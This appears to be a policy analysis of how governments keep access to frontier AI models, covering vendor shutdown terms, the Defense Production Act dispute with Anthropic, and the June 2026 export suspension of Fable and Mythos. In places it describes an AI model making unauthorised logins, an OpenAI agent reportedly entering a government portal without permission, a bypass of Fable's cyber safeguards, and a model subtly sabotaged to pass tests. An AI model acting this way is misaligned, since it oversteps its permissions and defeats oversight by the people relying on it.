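If the vendor asks for approval first, it has to reach the official who can give it. She is visiting a shelter with no phone reception and calls back at 3.30, when the model has already made ten logins. If she approves a shutdown, 1,400 messages go unhandled (3.5 hours at 400 an hour). If she refuses, the staff handle every message, but the model will have made 24 logins by 7.00. Waiting for her is slow, but even if the vendor had asked nobody, at OpenAI's pace in September it would not have stopped the model until 3.48.

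Rolling back to an earlier version takes an hour in this example, because the vendor has to load it and check that it works with the agency's software. Staff work alone during that hour and miss 400 messages. They then handle 500 messages an hour with the older model and miss 100 an hour for 4.5 hours, which brings the total missed to 850. This option works only if the vendor has kept an earlier version ready and that version doesn't have the same fault.

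The vendor could instead block logins and outgoing actions at 1.30 but let the model keep reading and sorting messages. Staff would then update the map and call the ambulances themselves, which would again limit them to 500 messages an hour. By 7.00 they would have missed 5.5 × 100 = 550 messages.

| Response | Unauthorised logins | Messages unhandled by 7.00 | When it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
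| Immediate shutdown at 1.30 | 2 | 2,200 | The model is doing grave harm and no narrower measure will stop it |
| Approval first, then shutdown at 3.30 | 10 | 1,400 | The vendor doesn't know what depends on the model, and the fault does little harm meanwhile |
| Rollback, complete at 2.30 | 2 | 850 | A recent update caused the fault |
| Reduced functions from 1.30 | 2 | 550 | The harm comes through the model's connections to other systems |

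Reducing the model's functions is the best response here, because its sorting was sound and only its logins were a problem. If it had started hiding messages from one district, blocking its actions would not have helped, and a rollback would have been better. If it had been altering patients' records and the vendor couldn't be sure of blocking every route, the danger to patients could have justified the shutdown.

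However, the continuity term forbids the vendor to take even the best option without approval, because a model that can no longer act on other systems counts as degraded. The parties could solve this by approving some measures in advance. For example, the contract might let the vendor block outgoing actions immediately, but require it to phone the agency within 15 minutes and allow the agency's duty officer to restore those actions. A complete shutdown could still need the officer's consent unless people outside the agency are in immediate danger. The agency would have to keep somebody on duty all night, which is reasonable for an emergency service.

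The agency itself should also be able to stop the model. In negotiations with Anthropic, the Department proposed a commitment to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", according to thezvi. Anthropic's lawyers worried that "as appropriate" would let the Department avoid the obligation. A firm commitment would be most useful on a classified network, where a vendor that can't see the model's activity would never have received the alert at 1.15. If the vendor learned of the fault from another customer or its own tests, it could only phone the agency.

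Even on its own systems, a vendor may discover a problem too late to act on it during most emergencies. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. OpenAI noticed this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports.

### Who gets models that are too dangerous for general release?

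Some models are so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that their developers supply them only to selected users. An any-lawful-use term lets an agency use the model the vendor has supplied for any lawful purpose, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to supply one of these restricted models or a different version with fewer safeguards.

NASA and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos in April 2026. By June, the US government had a large say in who could have such models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, and Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. A week earlier, the President had told the national security agencies to make sure that vendors could not do this to deployed systems. Two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some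 "trusted" US organisations, which TechCentral does not name.

Similarly, at the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. Altman accepted the need for safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and warned against making it permanent.

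An executive order from earlier in June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to their trusted partners. This gives the government time to look for threats, but no right to use the models in its operations afterwards. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had access to GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber evaluations. An evaluator may need a model only until the test ends, but an agency defending a power grid against hackers needs to know that it will still have the model next month.

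OpenAI also reserves the full version of GPT-6 Astra for selected users, and the public record does not show which agencies have access or on what terms. It does not show the terms for Mythos 5 either. An agency that expects to need such a model during a cyberattack should apply, pass the vetting and agree the terms in advance, because an existing contract for the ordinary version may not cover the restricted one.

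### What do the safety frameworks say about government users?

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, allowed the company to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic first had to show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring the users and restricting access, provided the same assurance. An agency could qualify as a trusted user, but not just by being a government body. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, also listed limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard.

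Anthropic's 2024 policy also covered models already in use. If a model needed stronger safeguards and the company could not reduce the risk any other way, it would replace the model with a less capable one. This resembles the rollback in the earthquake example, and a strict continuity term would forbid such a replacement without the agency's approval.

Both companies have changed their approach since then, so an agency can't rely on these versions for a contract it signs in late 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now considers its original framework, which it largely wrote in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI has also written about "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. An agency could reasonably ask whether this might mean reducing the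 capabilities of a system it already uses.

For Claude Gov, Anthropic could not carry out a withdrawal rule by itself. It could only warn the Department and offer a safer version.

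## Can a government compel access without a contract?

In his ultimatum of 24 February 2026, Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without Anthropic's agreement. The Act, a Korean War law, lets the President direct private industry for national defence.

News reports described this threat in two ways. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), the Pentagon would use the software whether or not Anthropic agreed. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), it would force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs". The first could mean using the same Claude with two limits removed from the contract, while the second seems to mean a different model. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor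 Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted the first, and argues that whether an order is legal depends on which of the two it demands.

Critics, including Rozenshtein, said this threat was inconsistent with Hegseth's other threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because Claude could hardly be both essential and dangerous. The two threats are partly compatible, since a country may depend on a factory, distrust its owner and want to take it over. But a production order would have left Anthropic in charge, with its staff still training the models that the Department feared they might sabotage.

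By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation, according to Lawfare. As a result, no court has ruled on using the Act this way. Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, reports that some experts considered such a use unprecedented.

### How the Defense Production Act works

Agencies routinely use their power to give orders a priority rating, either DO or the more urgent DX. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, but in an emergency that has already begun, the buyer can demand an answer within six hours. A supplier that accepts must put rated work ahead of unrated work when the two conflict. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so an AI vendor with a rated order could get cloud computing ahead of customers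 with unrated orders.

A supplier can reject a rated order only on grounds listed in the Commerce Department's rules. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the supplier doesn't supply the item or perform the service. Commerce can override these grounds. The list does not include a fear that the customer will misuse the product.

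The second power, allocation, lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and has rarely used it since, except for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Defense Production Act requires the President to make two findings only when the government wants to control a material's general distribution in the marketplace: that the material is scarce and critical, and that the military can't get enough of it without serious hardship to civilian buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings more broadly, as a condition for using these powers at all. Under the statute, an order for one department's use of Claude would not need them.

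Presidents have delegated both powers to six departments. Commerce handles most industrial goods and services and lets the Pentagon place rated orders under its rules. Hegseth could therefore have sent Anthropic a rated order himself, but he would have needed Commerce's help to remove the company's grounds for rejecting it.

Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term matters to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, expects that a vendor would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the government's order.

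The government pays for what it orders. Section 707 of the Act forbids the supplier to charge more or impose different terms than it does for comparable orders. It also protects the supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result, but it does not cover every loss. During the Vietnam War, the government used the Act to make the chemical company Hercules produce Agent Orange. Hercules later paid nearly $19 million to settle with veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to reimburse it. A vendor forced to supply a model for targeting might likewise have to pay claims itself if the model misidentified a target.

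### Is the Act in force?

The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, though the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Section 2004 of a stopgap law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to the current one, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law was signed on 2 September. The previous extension was part of the annual defence bill, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls this year's bill uncertain.

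After a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts. An emergency agency that expects to need priority this winter should therefore get its contract rated before 11 December.

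A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would also let the President use his priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The condition might not restrain a determined President much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and keep dozens in force for years.

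### Four demands on a vendor

The government could most easily defend a demand that a vendor serve an agency before other customers. It regularly uses priority ratings for software and IT services, and the Act's definition of national defence includes preparing for and responding to disasters. The Biden administration also used another part of the Act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, so a vendor would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

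Suppose that during a flood a vendor can answer 100,000 requests a minute but receives 140,000, of which 3,000 come from the federal emergency agency. If the vendor treats all customers alike, it answers about 71% of requests, and the agency gets 2,143 answers. A rated order puts the agency first, so it gets all 3,000, and the other customers share the remaining 97,000 answers among 137,000 requests. Their success rate falls by less than one percentage point. The order doesn't require the vendor to change its product or its opinion of the customer, which is probably why nobody in the dispute with Anthropic objected to this power.

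Making a vendor keep serving an agency goes further, because the vendor may want to leave. The Act's text is fairly favourable to the government. The President can require "acceptance and performance" of an order by anyone capable of filling it, and a vendor that still sells the model to others can hardly claim not to supply it. There is also a good precedent from January 2001, when a Californian utility was close to bankruptcy and gas companies were refusing to sell to it because they feared it would not pay. President Clinton used the Act, together with a natural gas law, to make them keep selling, and President Bush extended the orders into February. The orders lasted less than three weeks, apparently without a court ruling on whether they were lawful, so they offer less support for years of compulsory service. They also concerned a standard commodity. A vendor that had retired a model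 for all its customers could argue that it no longer supplied it.

The two sides disagree mainly over the third demand, that a vendor drop a usage restriction. The Pentagon would argue that Claude without the two limits is the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell a version without them to anyone. Its usage policy also looks like one of the "regularly established terms" that a supplier may insist on, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

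Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power, with its phrase "upon such conditions", arguably favours the government. This seems a little generous, because allocating something normally means deciding who gets a limited supply, and the Department already had its copy of Claude. Commerce's own rules reserve allocation for cases where priority ratings can't secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy. The government could reply that unrestricted frontier models were in short supply, but on that reading almost any term a buyer dislikes would create a shortage. Commerce could change its rules but not the statute, and the Supreme Court has recently been unwilling to find sweeping economic powers in ambiguous laws. It struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

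On a classified network, the Department might not have needed an order. Anthropic could neither see a forbidden use nor stop it, and a court would probably have awarded the company damages at most. But the Department presumably wanted to use Claude lawfully, and a formal order would also have reassured the officers and contractors who had to carry out the work.

Forced retraining is the hardest demand to justify. A model trained to do what its predecessor refused looks much more like a new product, and a supplier may reject an order for a service it doesn't perform. But the government can point to the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. Some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things those companies don't normally make. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues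 that Congress should have written such a power clearly if it wanted one.

The best-known modern example gives the government limited support. In March 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer and didn't contest the order, so no court had to decide whether the government can force a company to make a product it has never sold.

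Apple resisted when the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make it write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, reasoning that the government was asking for a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger legal position against an AI vendor than it had against Apple.

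Anthropic would also be in a weaker position than Apple in one respect. Anthropic already trains special models for national security users and has helped an agency whose legitimate requests Claude refused, so it can't easily claim that it never adjusts a model for the government. It would have to argue that each adjustment is a separate service. A court might accept that argument for a model designed to select human targets, but probably not for one that answers more questions about toxic chemicals.

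### Speech and property

A vendor could argue that retraining under orders is compelled speech, which the First Amendment generally prohibits. On this view, a developer makes editorial choices when it decides what its model will say, and the government may not make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some decisions by social media companies about what to show users as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. In 2023, it ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites whose message she opposed.

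The objection is much weaker for the other three demands. In 2006 the Court held that Congress could require universities to admit military recruiters on the same terms as other employers, because hosting a recruiter doesn't make the university a speaker for the army, and the university can still protest. A vendor told to serve an agency first is in a similar position. The objection may be stronger against an order to drop a usage restriction, but the vendor could still tell the public that it disagreed. If officials issued an order to punish a vendor for its public statements, the vendor could bring a different challenge, the retaliation claim on which Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic.

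The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, but does not stop it from taking the property. A rated order at the normal price is probably not a taking. Seizing a model's weights would be different, because the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984. The Court has also required compensation for indirect losses, such as the customers lost by an Omaha laundry that the army took over during the Second World War. The weights of a frontier model would be much harder to price than a laundry, because developers almost never sell them outright.

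The government would also need a law that allowed the seizure. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not, on his own authority, seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress let the Act's provisions on requisitioning property expire the following year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 1948 military draft law still lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces, but it covers "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that a hosted AI service is either.

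### A threat can work without an order

Hegseth might have got what he wanted without testing his legal authority. Baker writes that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some cases, and a vendor with investors and other customers may prefer a bad contract to a year of litigation. In a 1976 case about late aircraft deliveries, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer could rely on the Act as a defense when informal government pressure had led it to put military orders first, even without a formal rating for each order.

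Officials may have considered using the Act as leverage again. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* cited a Washington Post report that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act would not have let them appoint Huang, but they could have used it to make Nvidia shift production towards military projects. An unnamed Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

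Using the Act this way is politically risky because Congress must regularly renew its powers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. An administration that threatened one vendor into complying could also lose its priority ratings for munitions if Congress didn't renew those powers.

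### Emergency powers in the EU and the UK

The European Union and the United Kingdom have both written emergency laws that could affect AI suppliers, but neither gives officials a routine power like the American rating.

| | US: Defense Production Act, Title I | EU: Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials can use it | When they consider an order necessary for national defence, which includes disaster response | After the Council, which represents the member states, has declared an emergency in the internal market | When an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is too slow or too weak |
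| Can the company refuse? | Only on listed grounds | Yes, but its acceptance is binding | Not if the emergency regulations require it to comply |
| Duration | As long as the order lasts | Up to six months, renewable | 30 days, or seven if Parliament does not approve |
| Payment | The normal price | The price in the order it accepts | Regulations may permit requisition with or without compensation |

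The EU's act, Regulation 2024/2747, has applied since 29 May 2026. Once the Council has declared an emergency, the European Commission can list "crisis-relevant" goods and services and, as a last resort, send companies priority-rated requests. A company can decline, but if it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts and can be fined if it doesn't. It is protected from claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

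AI services could in principle appear on the Commission's list if vital public functions depended on them. But the rules on priority requests are designed for the production and supply of goods, and a hosted model is much more like a service than a good. The regulation also leaves national security to the member states, some of which have stronger powers of their own. France's defence code, for example, lets the government requisition people, goods and services when the life of the nation is threatened.

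The British law is far broader on paper. Emergency regulations can do anything an act of Parliament could, including requisitioning property, as long as the measure is proportionate and respects human rights. That is broad enough to cover an order to keep a hosted model running for hospitals or the fire service. However, the emergency must be serious, and the maximum penalty for disobeying is three months in prison or a fine. Ministers did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic, preferring ordinary legislation.

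A less dramatic British power might be more useful. Under section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, require a telecommunications operator in the UK to provide services for dealing with an emergency or assisting the intelligence agencies. The definition of an operator already extends well beyond telephone companies. It might cover a company that runs a chatbot, but the drafters were thinking of communications, and a vendor could reasonably argue that a model that analyses satellite images doesn't carry communications.

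### What an order cannot secure

Grogan argues that a government that holds a model's weights controls the capability on its own terms, whatever happens to the vendor's policies, finances or staff. This is largely true of the copy the government holds, although somebody has to run it.

If a government obtains a model that needs 16 specialised chips to serve 20 people at once, it will need 100 copies and 1,600 chips to serve 2,000 analysts at once. It will also need the power, a data centre and the software that divides the work across the chips. If the developer wrote that software for its own machines, the government may spend weeks making it work elsewhere, by which time a flood would be over.

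The government can at least compel the supply of chips. The Defense Production Act was written for scarce physical resources like chips and data centre capacity, and a priority rating would put an agency's orders ahead of other customers' orders.

The Act expressly excludes contracts of employment, so a government can order a company to do the work but cannot stop its researchers from resigning. When Britain requisitioned merchant ships for the Falklands war in 1982, most sailed with their civilian crews, who were willing to go. The staff of an AI company that had just lost a public fight over autonomous weapons might not be willing to do the work.

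Even the developer's employees who stayed would be hard to supervise. A model is harder to inspect than a steel plate, which can be measured against its specification, because a model that has become slightly worse at an unusual task may pass every test the government thought to run. Officials who suspected the developer of sabotage before the order would have more reason to worry after it, and they would need the developer's own experts to confirm or dispel the suspicion.

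## What happens when the vendor is subject to another state's law?

A government agency can lose access to a foreign vendor's model even if it has a contract and the vendor wants to serve it, because the vendor has to obey its own government. The emergency powers of the EU and the UK do little to prevent this. A British minister might order an American company's London office to keep a model running, but the US government can order the company's headquarters to stop.

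Most governments get nearly all the frontier models they use from vendors subject to another state's law. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures from the Center for a New American Security according to which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

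Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to about 50 organisations. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

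The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the two sides later described it very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

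Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern.

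| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic gives it to selected partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables it for everyone | Anthropic disables it for everyone |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | Commerce exempts "certain trusted partners", and some US organisations regain access |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
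| 1 July | Anthropic restores it worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is back, a day after saying it was still arranging wider access with the government |

The exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and its trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic describes the organisations that regained access as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at an American power company might therefore have regained access to Mythos before any power company in Canada did.

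Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A foreign agency that used Fable to repair its software would have had no part in the negotiations and would have got back a slightly less useful tool.

### Is using a model an export?

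Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect without public rule-making. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cites two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because the letter restricted foreign nationals of every country.

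U.S. export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights would probably count as technology, but an ordinary user sends a prompt and receives an answer without getting the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

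Commerce could argue that a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy of it, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds that giving a foreigner in the United States the running version of an ordinary program doesn't count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible, since some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That would justify a ban on those outputs more easily than a ban on the whole model.

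An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. A foreign agency therefore can't count on an American court to stop a similar order, and even a successful lawsuit could take longer than the eighteen days this one was in force.

### Did any foreign public body have to stop work?

Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. That must be true of any that were using the two models, since every user lost access to them. However, the legal analysis Woodward and Rogoyski cite does not mention such users, and the public record does not identify a foreign agency whose work stopped.

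This is probably because Fable had been available for three days and, as Forrester's *Total Recall* points out, most enterprises had not yet built it into their products and services. A similar order against a model that agencies had used for a year would do far more damage.

The clearest effect on a foreign public body came later, at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed it.

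*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on 11 October, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If the report is right, American policy interrupted the work of a foreign public body, though not of an emergency service. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

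### Why a better contract doesn't solve the problem

A vendor cannot validly promise to do what its own government may forbid. Suppose a Portuguese fire agency pays €6 million a year for an American model, under a contract that requires 180 days' notice before any withdrawal. If the US government orders the vendor to stop immediately, the vendor must break either the contract or American export law. Breaking the contract might cost it a few million euros in damages. A wilful export violation can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so the vendor will break the contract.

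The vendor might not owe damages, because cloud contracts often excuse a company that is obeying a government order. The agency could refuse to accept such an exception, but damages would still come too late to help with the fires.

A contract can still oblige the vendor to warn the agency as soon as the law allows, challenge the order in court and help the agency move to an alternative. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe (discussed in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary.

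An AI developer could make a similar promise about a model's weights, but it would risk its most valuable asset. The agency's copy would also remain partly under American control. The June licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a similar order might prevent the agency from passing the copy to another ministry or receiving an update.

The Pentagon faced an unwilling vendor, which it could bargain with, exclude or threaten. A foreign government may face a vendor that is willing to serve it but forbidden to by US law, and a threat would work only if the vendor feared it more than the risk of prison in the United States. NSPM-11 protects only American agencies, and only from companies and adversaries, so it does not stop the US government from cutting off an ally.

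American users also lost access to Fable and Mythos in June, but American officials could end the suspension with a letter, while foreign leaders had to ask them to. By 15 June Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. European leaders met Trump and Amodei around the G7 summit that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

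### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. American companies then risked penalties for providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

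Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". Its denial therefore covers the Court as an institution, not Khan's account. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the Court made the final decision. If the Court disconnected its own prosecutor to protect everyone else's service, the sanctions worked without the US government having to order Microsoft to do anything.

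According to the New York Times, Microsoft then changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. When the United States sanctioned four of the Court's judges in June, Microsoft left their accounts running.

European institutions began to look for alternatives. In June 2025 Denmark's digital ministry announced that it would start moving its staff to LibreOffice, an open-source office package. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The same month, the European Commission opened a €180 million tender for cloud services that took the bidders' exposure to foreign law into account. In 2026 it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's own infrastructure. Some of these plans were made for other reasons, such as saving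 money, so the email case can't explain all of them.

Office software is also much easier to replace than a frontier model. An agency can write nearly any letter in LibreOffice that it could write in Microsoft Word, but if it needs Mythos to find weaknesses in a power grid, it has no European alternative.

### Can governments guarantee access to each other?

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that depend on foreign models to negotiate standing guarantees. Under these, the producing state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies first, exempt some of the allies' users and offer remedies. The United States already has legally non-binding security-of-supply arrangements for defence goods with Britain, Japan, India and other countries, in which each side helps the other get priority for urgent orders.

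An agreement on AI could solve a problem that made the June suspension so broad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality overnight, but it could easily keep a list of a few hundred government accounts. If Washington and London had approved such a list beforehand, the June letter could have exempted British emergency services from the start, whereas the trusted partners waited two weeks for their exemption.

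Such agreements are weak because governments change their minds. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. In December 2025 the United States paused a technology agreement with Britain after a disagreement over trade, three months after signing it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis.

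A country may also have to make concessions to get access. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has an agreement with the United States for a huge data-centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A country that supplies something the Americans need has a better bargaining position. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the world's leading maker of machines that print advanced chips.

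### Domestic hosting and national models

Hosting an American vendor's model in a local data centre keeps data in the country, but the vendor is still subject to American law. In June, customers who used Fable through the large cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to the model's supplier. Domestic hosting gives real protection only if the state also holds the weights and is legally allowed to run them.

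| Response | Cost, according to Woodward and Rogoyski | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | Mostly diplomatic concessions | The other government can withdraw |
| Domestic computers running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Foreign chips, and no automatic right to newer models |
| Open-weight model adapted to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | Dependence on whoever publishes the next base model |
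| National model at the frontier | $1 billion to $3 billion for one model by late 2027 | The state has to pay again for each new generation |

These are rough estimates from a draft that has not been peer reviewed, but the gap between adapting a model and training a frontier model is far larger than any likely error.

Keeping up with frontier models costs a country more than catching up once. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If a run costs $500 million this year, the next two would cost $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion, for a total of $4.6 billion, excluding most of the experiments and salaries. A country willing to be two years behind would pay much less, because better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. In two years, it could match this year's model for about $63 million,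 an eighth of the cost.

India has mostly chosen to build models for its own needs. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers and supports Indian models. It backs Sarvam, a developer that trains models on Indian languages for uses including health and education. The Mission's whole budget is roughly what a single frontier training run may cost by 2027, so it is too small to make India a frontier developer. But it can give a rural health service a tool that works in its patients' own language and that no foreign government can switch off remotely.

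Smaller countries can share the cost of building their own AI systems. Latin American countries have Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February 2026, and Southeast Asia has SEA-LION. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. But the members of a shared project must agree on who gets the computers first when several have an emergency at once.

RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme has built on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This reduces Singapore's dependence on the United States without requiring it to train a model from scratch. However, China could restrict future versions, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that governments store the weights themselves and own enough computers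 to run them. A model kept in reserve this way may be less capable than the service it replaces.

### What can Britain afford?

Britain has excellent AI researchers but no frontier developer of its own. DeepMind, which began in London, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the June order raised concerns about Britain's reliance on American technology. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

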